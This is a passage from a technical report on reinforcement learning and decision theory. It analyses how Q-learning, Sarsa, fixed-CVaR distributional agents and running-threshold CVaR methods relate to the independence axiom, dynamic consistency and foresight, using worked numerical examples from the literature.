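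When γ(x) = 1, this amounts to a fair coin toss between two futures, one of which begins with the extra event x. The agent must not care which future x is attached to, even if it much prefers one of them and x delays it. When γ(x) is smaller, the axiom requires that adding x multiply the difference in value between A and B by exactly γ(x). Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if rewards and discounts of the form r(x) + γ(x)u(τ) represent them. The new axiom takes the place of additivity if γ(x) is fixed at 1, and of memorylessness if γ(x) can be any positive number.

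The theorem holds in both directions, so a goal that violates independence has no representation of this kind. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximise one average reward while keeping a second at or above zero. Suppose the second reward is a safety score, and A earns 1 with a safety score of 0, B earns 3 with a score of −1, and C earns 0 with a score of +1. The agent prefers A to B because B breaks the constraint. If A and B are each mixed half and half with C, both mixtures satisfy the constraint, and the agent prefers the mixture with B because it earns 1.5 on average instead of 0.5. Risk-sensitive objectives can also fall outside the theorem.

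A designer can put safety first without giving up independence by dropping continuity instead, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) do in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. The reward then becomes a list of numbers that the agent compares in order of priority, so that the smallest improvement in safety outweighs any amount of income. Independence and memorylessness still hold, and an optimal policy keeps many of the properties it has with ordinary rewards.

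Bowling and colleagues allow that the preferences in these theorems may belong to the designer, with the agent only receiving the rewards. Either way, the axioms describe the goal, so the fact that programs trained on expected reward satisfy independence at this level is not evidence that money pumps would pressure other agents into satisfying it. Because the theorems concern goals, they also do not guarantee that a program trained on such rewards will learn the right values.

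### Q-learning, Sarsa and the cliff

An agent that does not know the probabilities cannot solve the Bellman equation directly. It can instead keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each state and action, and correct an entry each time it acts. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the rule

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

Here R is the reward, S′ is the new state, and α sets how far each correction moves the estimate. The rule uses R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) as a better estimate of action A's value, which assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state.

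Sarsa makes one change:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γQ(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

A′ is the action the agent actually takes next. The name lists the five quantities in the rule: state, action, reward, state, action.

If the agent always took the action with the highest estimate, it would never find out whether another was better. So it commonly acts at random a fraction ε of the time and takes the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Q-learning estimates future reward as if the agent will take no more random actions, while Sarsa takes them into account.

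Sutton and Barto show the consequences in a grid with a cliff along its bottom edge, between the start and the goal. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. There is no discounting, and ε is 0.1. Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the cliff edge, and random steps sometimes take the agent over. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. During training Sarsa collects more reward per episode, even though Q-learning has found the values of the better policy.

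The detour raises the agent's expected reward because it makes falls less likely. An agent on the edge moves at random 10% of the time, and one of the four directions leads off the cliff, so it falls by accident on 0.1 × ¼ = 2.5% of its steps. Over a cliff ten squares long, its chance of falling is roughly 22% on each attempt, and a fall loses it 100 points and forces it to walk back. Walking one row higher adds only two steps, and a fall from there normally takes two random steps down.

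A Q-learner resembles the naive chooser in failing to foresee that it will depart from its plan. Suppose the agent could give up 1 point before setting out to have a fence built along the cliff. A fully trained Q-learner would refuse, because it estimates the value of each route as if it will always take the best action, which never leads over the edge. A Sarsa agent would accept, because the fence makes the short route safe and saves at least two steps. The sophisticated chooser likewise gives something up to bind itself to the gamble. However, the naive chooser departs from its plan because its preferences change at the node, whereas the Q-learner departs only through random moves that its values leave out. Its preferences stay the same, and at every square it still ranks the planned step highest. Both its objective and the values it learns are ordinary averages, so this failure of foresight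 doesn't violate independence.

Whether either agent has foresight also depends on how someone uses it after training:

| | Exploration stays on | Exploration is off |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | walks along the edge and sometimes falls; its estimates are too high | walks along the edge safely; its estimates are correct |
| Sarsa, trained with exploration | takes the detour; its estimates are about right | takes the detour without needing to; its estimates are too low |

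To find out whether a program predicts its own behaviour, a tester therefore has to use the exploration rate the program will have in use. If the designer instead reduces ε gradually to zero during training, both methods end up with the optimal policy, though Sarsa does so only if the agent also keeps trying every action in every state.

Q-learning and Sarsa differ in which policy the update uses to predict the agent's future choices. Expected Sarsa, a variant of Sarsa, averages the estimates for the next state's actions, weighted by each action's probability under a given policy. If that policy is the agent's own, the update takes exploration into account as Sarsa does, but without the noise of sampling a single action. If the policy always takes the action with the highest estimate, the method is identical to Q-learning. In cliff-walking experiments by Harm van Seijen and colleagues, which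 Sutton and Barto reproduce, Expected Sarsa kept Sarsa's advantage over Q-learning and did better than Sarsa over a wide range of step sizes.

Learning also affects history-independence, though less directly. A fall changes the table, so the agent may choose differently at the same square in the next episode. This change is a response to evidence about the environment, and a tester can prevent it by freezing the table. Even with learning on, surviving the first draw in the $3,000 tree would not affect the next choice, because these rules update the entry for the state the agent has just left, not the one it has entered. This holds only if the table has a separate entry for every state.

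### Values that assume impossible combinations of choices

Most problems have too many states for a table; backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰. Programs therefore compute their estimates with a formula or a neural network that has far fewer adjustable numbers, or parameters, than there are states. Changing any parameter then alters the estimates for many states at once. Some combinations of choices also become impossible, because no setting of the parameters ranks the actions as those choices require at every state.

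Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, show that Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated value separately at each next state, without checking whether any single policy the agent can represent would make all those choices. They call the resulting error delusional bias.

Their example has four states in a row. Going forward from all four earns 2 at the end. At the first state, the agent can instead take an exit that pays 0.3 and has a 10% chance of putting it in the fourth state. Stopping anywhere else earns nothing. The program estimates the value of going forward with a single parameter θ:

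| State | Estimate for going forward | Estimate for stopping or taking the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8θ | a second parameter, φ |
| 2 | 0.8θ | 0 |
| 3 | −θ | 0 |
| 4 | −θ | φ |

The agent goes forward at state 2 only if θ is above zero, and at state 3 only if θ is below zero. No available policy does both, so the agent cannot get a return of 2. The best available policy takes the exit at state 1 and goes forward if it lands in state 4. Its average return is 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

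Q-learning does not find the better policy. A high estimate at state 3 raises the estimate for going forward from state 2. But this pushes θ up, which lowers the estimate at state 3. With ε = 0.5, the updates settle at θ ≈ −0.235 and φ ≈ 0.279. The agent then takes the exit at state 1 but stops if it lands in state 4, because 0.235 is less than 0.279, and it earns only 0.3. The formula could have represented the better policy, so its limits alone don't explain the loss.

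The order of training can make the failure worse. If the program trains on state 4, then 3, then 2, then 1, it comes to value going forward from state 1 at the full 2 points, which means θ = 2.5 in this formula. The agent then passes up the sure 0.3 and goes forward twice. It stops at state 3, where its estimate for going forward is now −2.5, so it never collects the 2 points.

The objective this agent was trained on satisfies independence, yet the agent behaves like those that violate independence in the dynamic-choice arguments. It starts a plan, abandons it halfway and ends up worse off than if it had never started. Seeing a program abandon a plan at a loss is therefore not enough to show that it has non-expected-utility preferences. No setting of θ makes this agent's forecast correct, so the failure is harder to remove than the one on the cliff, where switching off exploration corrects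 the Q-learner's forecast.

Q-learning can also overestimate values because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Sutton and Barto call this maximization bias. In their example, one action ends the episode with zero reward, and another leads to a state with many actions whose rewards are very noisy and average −0.1. Q-learning at first strongly favours the second action, because some of those noisy rewards happen to be high. The agent has misjudged the rewards of its later actions, whereas delusional bias is a mistake about which actions it will take. If a program's estimates exceed its actual returns, a tester would have to compare the later actions those estimates assume with the ones the program takes to know whether its foresight has failed.

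Lu and colleagues remove delusional bias by storing several values for each action. Each value has a record of the later choices it depends on, and the method discards the value if no single policy can make all of those choices. The agent then compares only plans that it can carry out, much as a sophisticated chooser rules out plans it would not follow. They prove that this finds the best available policy, but the method keeps a table entry for every state and action, which approximation was meant to avoid.

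It is less certain how much the problem matters in practice. Lu and colleagues argue that a larger network does not remove it, because no network of fixed size can represent every combination of choices. This does not show that training often runs into the combinations a network cannot represent. Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, looked for the effect in Atari video games, a standard test for Q-learning with neural networks. When an update assumed that the agent would take a certain action in a later state, they added a penalty if the network then rated other actions in that state more highly. They also tried a search that keeps several candidate networks, each trained on different assumptions about later choices. These methods improved Q-learning in a variety of games, sometimes dramatically, and the penalty helped even without the search.

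Su and colleagues conclude that delusion arises in practical applications. The evidence is indirect, since a penalty that discourages a network from changing its choices could also improve results by making training more stable. The three researchers who first described the problem are also among the paper's five authors. Still, the improvements suggest that ordinary Q-learning performed worse because it ignored whether its assumed choices were consistent.

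Policy-gradient methods can avoid the problem by adjusting the policy directly, in the direction that raises the average return. They judge a policy by what happens when the agent follows it, so their estimates are based on later choices that the policy really makes. *PC-PG* (2020) presents one such method and constructs a problem where it provably comes close to a return of at least ½, even though no good approximation of the values exists across all states. The paper's analysis gives no reason to expect a similar guarantee for Q-learning on that problem, but it doesn't prove that Q-learning fails there. Many policy-gradient programs rely on a learned value function to reduce noise, and errors in that function can still lead training away from the best available policy.

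## Agents that reapply a risk measure at every state

A designer who worries about rare disasters may not want an agent that maximises average reward. A popular alternative is to train the agent to predict the whole distribution of returns, then have it pick, at every state, the action whose worst outcomes are least bad. Such an agent violates independence by design. It can behave as the dynamic-choice arguments predict, preferring one plan at the start and a different one when it reaches a later state.

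### Learning the distribution of returns

Q-learning estimates one number for each state and action, the average return. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full probability distribution of the return, written Z(s, a). The Bellman equation then relates random quantities instead of averages:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γZ(S′, A′)

Here A′ is the action the program assumes the agent will take in the next state, S′. In each update, the program takes its estimated distribution of returns for S′ and A′, multiplies each return by γ, adds the reward, and moves its estimate for s and a towards the result.

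C51 represents the distribution of returns with a learned probability for each return on a fixed grid, while QR-DQN fixes the percentiles and learns the return at each one. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) introduced IQN, a network that takes any percentile as input and outputs the corresponding return. They point out that earlier distributional agents chose actions by their mean return, so the extra information improved learning without changing the agents' attitude to risk. Their agent can also choose by other summaries of the distribution, including CVaR.

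### CVaR and the independence axiom

CVaR at level α is the average of the worst α share of outcomes. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, use a formula that also works when a single outcome straddles the cut-off:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over s of { s − E[max(s − Z, 0)] / α }

The maximum occurs when s is the α-quantile, the lowest value z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α. For example, a lottery might have a 1% chance of −2, a 9% chance of 1 and a 90% chance of 2. At α = 0.1 the quantile is 1, and the CVaR is 1 − (0.01 × 3)/0.1 = 0.7. Averaging the worst tenth of the distribution directly also gives (0.01 × −2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 0.7.

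The $3,000 problem shows that CVaR violates independence. At α = 0.9, the agent ignores the best 10% of outcomes. An 80% chance of $4,000 is then worth 0.7 × 4,000/0.9 = $3,111, so the agent prefers it to a sure $3,000. But a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth only $444, less than the $500 for a 25% chance of $3,000. The preference reverses because ignoring the best 10% removes an eighth of an 80% chance of winning but half of a 20% chance. Many people make the opposite choices, which also violate the axiom.

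Dabney and colleagues knowingly give up the independence axiom. They draw on the economist Menahem Yaari, who replaced it in 1987 with an axiom about blending payoffs. Under Yaari's axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a blend of X and Z to the same blend of Y and Z, where blending averages the two lotteries' payoffs percentile by percentile. CVaR fits Yaari's theory, and for a single decision his axiom may be as reasonable as independence. In a problem with several steps, however, any chance event before a choice mixes the agent's options with whatever else might have happened, and independence governs such mixtures.

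### A plan that the agent abandons

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, call the practice of reapplying CVaR at the same level in every state "fixed CVaR". They illustrate its effect with two choices:

```
A ──left───> −4
│
└──right──> 90%: 2
            10%: B ──left───> 10%: −2, 90%: 1
                 │
                 └──right──> 0
```

With α = 0.1, going left at A is clearly worst, so the question is what to do at B. The returns look like this from the two states:

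| Choice at B | Returns seen from A | CVaR at A | CVaR at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1%: −2, 9%: 1, 90%: 2 | 0.7 | −2 |
| Right | 10%: 0, 90%: 2 | 0 | 0 |

From A, the best plan is to go left at B. The outcomes that pass through B are exactly the worst tenth of all outcomes, so the CVaR at A equals the average return at B, and going left has the higher average. At B, however, the agent considers only the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes. Going left then has a CVaR of −2, so the agent goes right.

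In the four-version test, this agent goes right in the fresh and node versions, and left in the commitment and one-stage versions. It therefore fails dynamic consistency but satisfies history-independence and reduction. It is history-independent because its estimates at B cover only returns still to come. Adding a record of past risks to the state would not change this, just as it would not for an exact maximiser of expected reward. Reduction holds when no choice intervenes, because the program combines the distributions from each stage before it applies CVaR. A two-stage lottery then has the same value as the equivalent single draw, provided both are discounted equally.

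Gagne and Dayan also simulated a grid in which the agent gets 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for quitting on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom. Each move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At α = 0.18, the fixed-CVaR agent heads for the right exit but turns back if it slips to a lower row. An agent that evaluated every choice from the starting state would keep going, because continuing gives a better CVaR for the whole episode.

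### Lim and Malik's proof

Lim and Malik prove by counterexample that the method does not, in general, converge to the best policy by either of two natural standards. These are static CVaR, applied once to the return of the whole episode, and nested CVaR, applied at each step to the CVaR of the next.

In their third example, the agent has a 70% chance of receiving 1 and a 30% chance of reaching a choice between a sure 0.05 and a gamble with a 70% chance of 1 and a 30% chance of nothing (p = 0.3 and ε = 0.05 in their notation). Let α = 0.2. At the choice, the worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes all pay nothing, so the agent takes the 0.05. Its CVaR for the whole episode is also 0.05. If it always gambled, it would end up with nothing in only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of episodes. The worst 20% of episodes would consist of that 9% and another 11% that pay 1, so the CVaR would be 0.11/0.2 = 0.55.

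The better policy in this example is to gamble at the choice, which requires no memory. The agent could carry out that policy but rejects it because it ignores the earlier 70% chance when it evaluates the choice. More memory would not help unless the agent also changed what it maximised.

The agent's choice in this example maximizes nested CVaR, but its choice in Lim and Malik's first example does not. There the agent chooses at the start between a sure 0.05 and a two-stage lottery that pays nothing if two 30% events both occur and 1 otherwise. The lottery's CVaR is again 0.55, so the agent takes it. Its nested CVaR is 0. If the first event occurs, the second stage has a CVaR of 0, because its worst fifth pays nothing. The first event has a 30% chance, so it accounts for the whole worst fifth of first-stage outcomes. An agent that maximized nested CVaR would therefore take the sure 0.05.

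Lim and Malik also compared the method with their own algorithm, which aims at static CVaR. In one test, the agent chose at each of three steps between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The noise partly cancels out over three steps, so the riskier action is better at every step once α is a little over 0.6. If the last step is considered alone, the riskier action is better only when α exceeds roughly 0.8, so fixed CVaR is too cautious between these levels. Their algorithm also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options. In the Atari game Asterix, fixed CVaR did worse than an ordinary mean-maximising agent even on CVaR, but this comparison covered only three training runs per method, and Lim and Malik say that longer training might change the outcome.

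### What the agent expects to do later

Whether a fixed-CVaR agent has foresight depends on A′, the next action used in its learning target. If A′ is the action with the best CVaR, the agent learns what will happen given its own later choices. If A′ is the action with the best mean, it learns what would happen if it maximised the mean from the next step onwards, which it won't do.

An example from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, shows how much this can matter. The agent chooses twice between a sure loss of 5 and a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 10. At α = 0.1, the gamble on its own has a CVaR of −10, so either version of the agent takes the sure loss at the second choice. The first choice depends on the forecast:

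| Action assumed in the target | Expects at the second choice | First choice | Second choice | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best CVaR | sure loss | sure loss | sure loss | −10 |
| Best mean | gamble | gamble | sure loss | −15 |

Gambling both times would have a CVaR of 79. (Zhou and colleagues print 7.9, which omits the division by α.) The agent with foresight refuses the first gamble because it predicts that it will refuse the second. Refusing improves its CVaR by 5 compared with the agent without foresight, but lowers its average return from 84 to −10.

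The first agent is a sophisticated chooser. If it were trained on a version of Gagne and Dayan's tree that let it bind itself at the start to going left at B, it would pay up to 0.7 to do so, and the money pump that uses a binding fee therefore works on it. The second agent resembles a naive chooser in that tree, because it expects to go left, would pay nothing to bind itself, and then goes right. It may differ from a naive chooser in other problems, because it expects to maximise the mean, whereas a naive chooser expects to follow the plan that is best by CVaR, which may not maximise the mean.

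Most of the published algorithms whose learning targets can be checked here give the agent foresight. In Dabney and colleagues' algorithm, A′ is the action that the agent's own risk measure favours, although, as in Q-learning, the forecast leaves out random exploration. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019), the target uses the action with the best CVaR, which the agent then takes. To encourage exploration, the algorithm overstates the returns of rarely tried actions, so during training the agent can predict its next action correctly but still misjudge what will follow.

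Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent entirely on data recorded from another policy. The target still takes A′ from the agent's own risk-averse policy, so the forecast concerns what this agent would do, not what the recorded policy did. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, also take A′ from the agent's own policy when training a driving agent for intersections without traffic lights. Their system has a safety filter that can change the chosen action before the car executes it. The target uses the action from before this correction, so the forecast can be wrong wherever the filter would intervene.

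The exception is the driving agent in *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll, 2019), which is trained to maximise the mean and applies a risk measure only when it drives. Its learned distributions therefore assume that it will maximise the mean in later states, when it will actually apply the risk measure there too. Hoel, Wolff and Laine object in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) that this approach is theoretically inconsistent and can lead to arbitrary decisions.

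### Errors in the learned distributions

Even with the right target, a trained network may predict returns badly. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) audited C51, QR-DQN and IQN agents on three simplified Atari games. Prasad looked for states where the learned distributions implied a trade-off in risk between the agent's two best actions, so that a risk-averse agent might choose differently from a mean-maximiser. Prasad then restarted the game from saved copies of each state 2,000 times per action and compared the actual returns with the predicted ones.

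The actual returns refuted 40% to 95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs, depending on the algorithm and game, and confirmed none. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and every continuation gave the same return, yet the network predicted different risks for the two actions. Training an agent on the action with the best CVaR did not help; the audit refuted 88% to 98% of its strongest predictions. The networks can learn real differences in risk, since the audit confirmed nearly all of those that Prasad had built into a test game.

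The restarted games followed the agent's own policy, so the network was wrong about where the agent's actions would lead, though not necessarily about which actions the agent would take. Like maximization bias, then, these errors are not strictly failures of foresight. But an agent that acts on a difference in risk that doesn't exist may also abandon a plan for no good reason.

### How researchers now regard the method

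Specialists in risk-averse reinforcement learning have largely accepted Lim and Malik's result. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) repeats that applying a fixed risk measure at every step optimises neither static nor nested risk, and adds that it often makes the agent too cautious. In another 2025 paper, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, Moghimi and Ku say the approach is widely adopted because it is simple, but call it "naive" and often suboptimal. (They mean that the method is unsophisticated, not that the agent is a naive chooser.) *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites Lim and Malik's result against several algorithms, including those of Dabney and colleagues and Keramati and colleagues.

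The older reading still appears outside this group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes IQN's way of sampling percentiles as producing policies that maximise the chosen risk measure. That is true of each choice taken separately, but a reader could easily think it means that the policies maximise the risk measure of the whole episode's return.

Some designers seem to have made a similar mistake. Armengol Urpí and colleagues say they aim to maximise a risk measure of the total return, and they justify policies that ignore the past by citing a theorem by Andrzej Ruszczyński. According to Lim and Malik, that theorem concerns nested risk measures instead. Keramati and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that the best policy for CVaR can depend on the rewards collected so far, but they settle for one that ignores those rewards because it is simpler and typically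 still achieves a high CVaR.

The method can reduce risk substantially. In a simulated driving task, Armengol Urpí and colleagues' agent learned to stop accelerating before it reached a speed at which it risked a large penalty. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 was 48, compared with about 16 for an agent that maximised mean return. However, its average return was also 48, compared with about 80 for the mean-maximising agent. Reapplying CVaR probably does little harm when caution is the right policy throughout the episode. The danger is greater in problems like Lim and Malik's third example, where a choice that looks reckless on its own makes the whole episode safer.

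## Agents that remember their running total

A fixed-CVaR agent abandons its plan because it evaluates every state as if the episode began there. To carry out the plan that was best at the start, an agent must evaluate each later choice by its effect on the whole episode. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) showed that an agent can do this for static CVaR by adding one number to its state.

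### A threshold that falls as rewards come in

The method uses the earlier formula for CVaR, the highest value of s − E[max(s − Z, 0)]/α over all thresholds s. Here max(s − Z, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which the return Z falls below s. To find the policy with the highest CVaR, the designer maximises this expression over both policies and thresholds, in either order. The designer can therefore fix s, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall, and repeat this for other values of s to see which makes the expression largest.

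With s fixed, the search for a policy is an ordinary decision problem. If the agent receives a reward r, the rest of the episode only has to make up the difference, so the agent updates its threshold to

s′ = (s − r)/γ

Dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later rewards. The agent's state now pairs the environment's state with the current threshold. The expected final shortfall satisfies a Bellman equation over these pairs, so the agent can find its best actions by working backwards. Bäuerle and Ott prove that no policy that uses the full history does better than the best policy that uses only the pair.

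*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces the idea of enlarging the state back at least to a 1977 paper on expected-utility control. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, describe the threshold as a budget that each reward reduces, so the shortfall is whatever remains at the end.

### The plan in the two-choice tree

In Gagne and Dayan's tree, an agent that goes right at A gets 2 unless it lands in B, where it chooses between a gamble on −2 or 1 (left) and a sure 0 (right). It receives no reward on the way to B, so it arrives there with the threshold it started with. At α = 0.1, some possible thresholds compare as follows:

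| Threshold s | Expected shortfall at B, left | Expected shortfall at B, right | Better choice at B | s − (expected shortfall from A)/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | right | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | left | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | left | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2 | left | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3 | left | −8.3 |

With a threshold of 1, going left falls short by 3 one time in ten, so its expected shortfall is 0.3. Going right always falls short by 1. The agent reaches B in a tenth of episodes, so if it goes left there, its expected shortfall from A is 0.03, and 1 − 0.03/0.1 = 0.7. (Any threshold from 1 to 2 gives the same value, because exactly a tenth of the returns are 1 or less.) The agent sets its threshold to 1, plans to go left at B, and does so if it gets there.

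If the episode began at B, the agent would choose a threshold of 0 and go right. In the four-version test, it therefore goes right in the fresh version and left in the other three. It satisfies dynamic consistency and reduction but violates history-independence, so it is a resolute chooser. It also has foresight, because its values at A are based on the choice it will make at B. Unlike a fixed-CVaR agent with foresight, it would not pay to bind itself to going left.

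### Two ways in which the past matters

The threshold never changes in this tree, so the agent does not need to keep a running total. It does need one in the following variant. Let α = 0.05, and suppose the agent has a 90% chance of 2, a 5% chance of reaching B with nothing, and a 5% chance of reaching B after collecting 1. The best starting threshold is again 1. If the agent reaches B with nothing, its threshold is still 1 and it goes left. If it has already collected 1, its threshold is 0. Going right then has no shortfall and going left has a shortfall of 0.2, so it goes right. This plan has a CVaR of 0.7.

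The agent's threshold at any point depends on the past in two ways. The subtraction reflects the rewards the agent has received, and the starting value depends on everything that could have happened, including branches that have since closed. If a tester describes the payoffs as final totals, the subtraction no longer counts as a response to history, but the starting value still does. In the original tree, the agent goes left at B only because there was once a 90% chance of 2.

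Whether the policy depends on history also depends on how the state is defined. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) describes the same agent's policy both as a function of the environment's state and the threshold, which needs no memory, and as a function of what happens in the environment, which needs the history because the agent computes the threshold from it. A tester who has fixed the state description in advance counts the threshold as history, like the resolute chooser's flag.

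The total an agent remembers may also differ from the total it received. Ni and Lai's agent never observes numerical rewards, so it estimates them from human comparisons between episodes. It subtracts these estimates from the threshold, and errors in them can change its later choices even when it knows exactly what has happened.

Bäuerle and Ott warn that "time-inconsistent" has several interpretations in the literature on risk. One definition they cite, by Alexander Shapiro, requires that the best current action not depend on paths that can no longer occur. Static CVaR fails that requirement, but in this report's terminology, that is a failure of history-independence. An agent that optimises static CVaR with a running threshold does not depart from its plan.

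### An expected-utility maximiser for one episode

Once the agent has fixed its threshold, minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising the average of

u(x) = min(x, s)

where x is the total return. This is an ordinary utility function. It rises one for one up to the threshold and is flat above it. For the rest of the episode the agent ranks lotteries over total returns exactly as the independence axiom requires, even though CVaR violates the axiom.

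The violation arises because the agent chooses a different threshold in different decision problems, which explains the reversal at α = 0.9 in the $3,000 problem. In the fresh version, the agent's best threshold is $4,000, and the gamble beats the sure sum by 3,200 to 3,000. In the one-stage version, its best threshold is $3,000, so money above that amount adds nothing, and the 25% chance wins by 750 to 600. Each choice maximises expected utility, but the utility functions differ. In the two-stage version, the agent sets its threshold to $3,000 at the start and so takes the sure sum at the node.

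Bäuerle and Ott suggest that a decision maker could choose s directly, instead of α, as a measure of risk aversion. An agent built that way would use the same utility function in every problem and would satisfy independence throughout.

Because the utility function is flat above the threshold, an agent that has just received 2 in the two-choice tree, and is already 1 above its threshold, would be indifferent to losing up to 1. Bäuerle and Ott give a similar example in which two plans have equal CVaR although one of them needlessly takes a loss on the lucky branch. Such an agent has no reason to refuse a pointless fee when things have gone well, and keeping to its plan does not protect it. A designer can break ties by average return, or use an objective that gives some weight to every outcome. Moghimi and Ku optimise a family of such objectives, called spectral risk measures, which are weighted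 mixtures of CVaRs at different levels. If the mixture includes the mean, the utility function keeps rising. Their program alternates between finding the best policy for a given utility function and recomputing the utility function from the resulting returns. No round makes the objective worse, but their proof does not guarantee that the program finds the best policy overall.

### Storing the risk level instead

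We can also describe the same plan without a threshold, by giving the CVaR level at which the agent appears to act in each state. This level is α times the ratio of the state's frequency in the worst α share of episodes to its frequency in all episodes. In the two-choice tree, B occurs in 10% of all episodes but in all of the worst 10%, so the ratio is 10 and the level is 0.1 × 10 = 1. At B the agent therefore acts like one that maximises the mean. Moghimi and Ku compute these levels to explain their trained agents' behaviour.

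It is tempting to go further and use the levels to find the policy. For any fixed policy, Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had shown that

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of Σᵢ wᵢ · CVaR at level αwᵢ/pᵢ of Z given state i

Here pᵢ is the probability of reaching next state i, and the weights wᵢ sum to 1, with no wᵢ above pᵢ/α. The weights act like an adversary who makes bad states more likely, by a factor of at most 1/α. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned this into a method for choosing policies by adding the risk level to the state and letting the agent pick the best action for each state and level. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to store on a grid. Several later algorithms adopted the method.

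Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that Chow and colleagues' method can miss the optimum however fine the grid. The formula is correct when the policy is fixed and the adversary responds to it. Chow and colleagues instead let the agent respond to the adversary, which can make the computed value too high.

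A small change to the two-choice tree shows the error. Suppose α = 0.5 and the agent has a 50% chance of receiving 0.5 and a 50% chance of reaching B. The level at B then equals the weight w that the adversary puts on B.

| What the agent does at B | Adversary's best w | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0 |
| Always left | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Whichever is better at level w | 0.3 | 0.35 |

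The best plan is to go left, with a CVaR of 0.25, but the 2015 method gives 0.35. It assumes that the agent goes right if the adversary concentrates on the worst outcomes at B and left if the adversary puts more weight on B as a whole. No actual policy can do both, so the error resembles the delusional bias of Q-learning. At w = 0.3 the two actions have equal CVaR at B, so the method doesn't favor going left, and if the agent goes right its CVaR is 0. With the running threshold, the agent would set s = 0.5 and go left.

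Hau and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem because the decomposition works for evaluating a fixed policy. The result undermines claims of optimality in several later papers and affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that store the running total are unaffected. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) also studies the failure, and Muni and colleagues cite both papers as showing that the decomposition does not recover the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues, writing a month after Hau and colleagues, still described the 2015 method as proven to converge to the optimal policy.

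### Making the threshold practical to learn

Bäuerle and Ott's method finds the right policy in principle, but it is awkward for a program that learns from experience, because the only signal, how far the agent has fallen short, arrives when the episode ends. Muni and colleagues point out a second problem in tasks without a fixed end. The Bellman equation has the intended solution only among value functions of a particular unbounded form. Among bounded functions, its only solution is zero everywhere, which gives the agent no basis for choosing an action.

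They solve both problems by paying the agent at each step for the progress it makes towards its threshold:

r̃ = max(s, 0) − max(s − r, 0)

In the two-choice tree, with s = 1, going left at B yields −2 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 0.7, and going right yields 0. The difference between the actions is the same as before, but the agent now gets feedback immediately. The new equation has one bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point.

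Because the threshold can be any number, their programs round it to a grid. Muni and colleagues bound the resulting error, which shrinks as the grid gets finer but can grow as α gets smaller. From each reward, their version of Q-learning computes how every threshold on the grid would have changed and updates all of them together. One training run therefore yields policies for every level of α.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and that sometimes slips. With 5,000 thresholds, Q-learning mostly matched the results of a program that knew the environment's probabilities. As α fell, the robot switched from a short route along the bottom of the map to a longer one with fewer craters. The two programs differed slightly for α between 0.5 and 0.6, around the point where the preferred route changes. These experiments all used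 tables, so they don't show how well the method works with neural networks.

Related work combines a running total with learned distributions of returns. Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues published a general version in 2025, which they call distributional dynamic programming. In *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024) describe its extra variable as a "stock" and report that Pires and colleagues identify conditions under which a policy needs only the environment's state and the stock. With this variable, a distributional agent can evaluate future returns together with past rewards, as static CVaR requires.

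### Training on whole episodes

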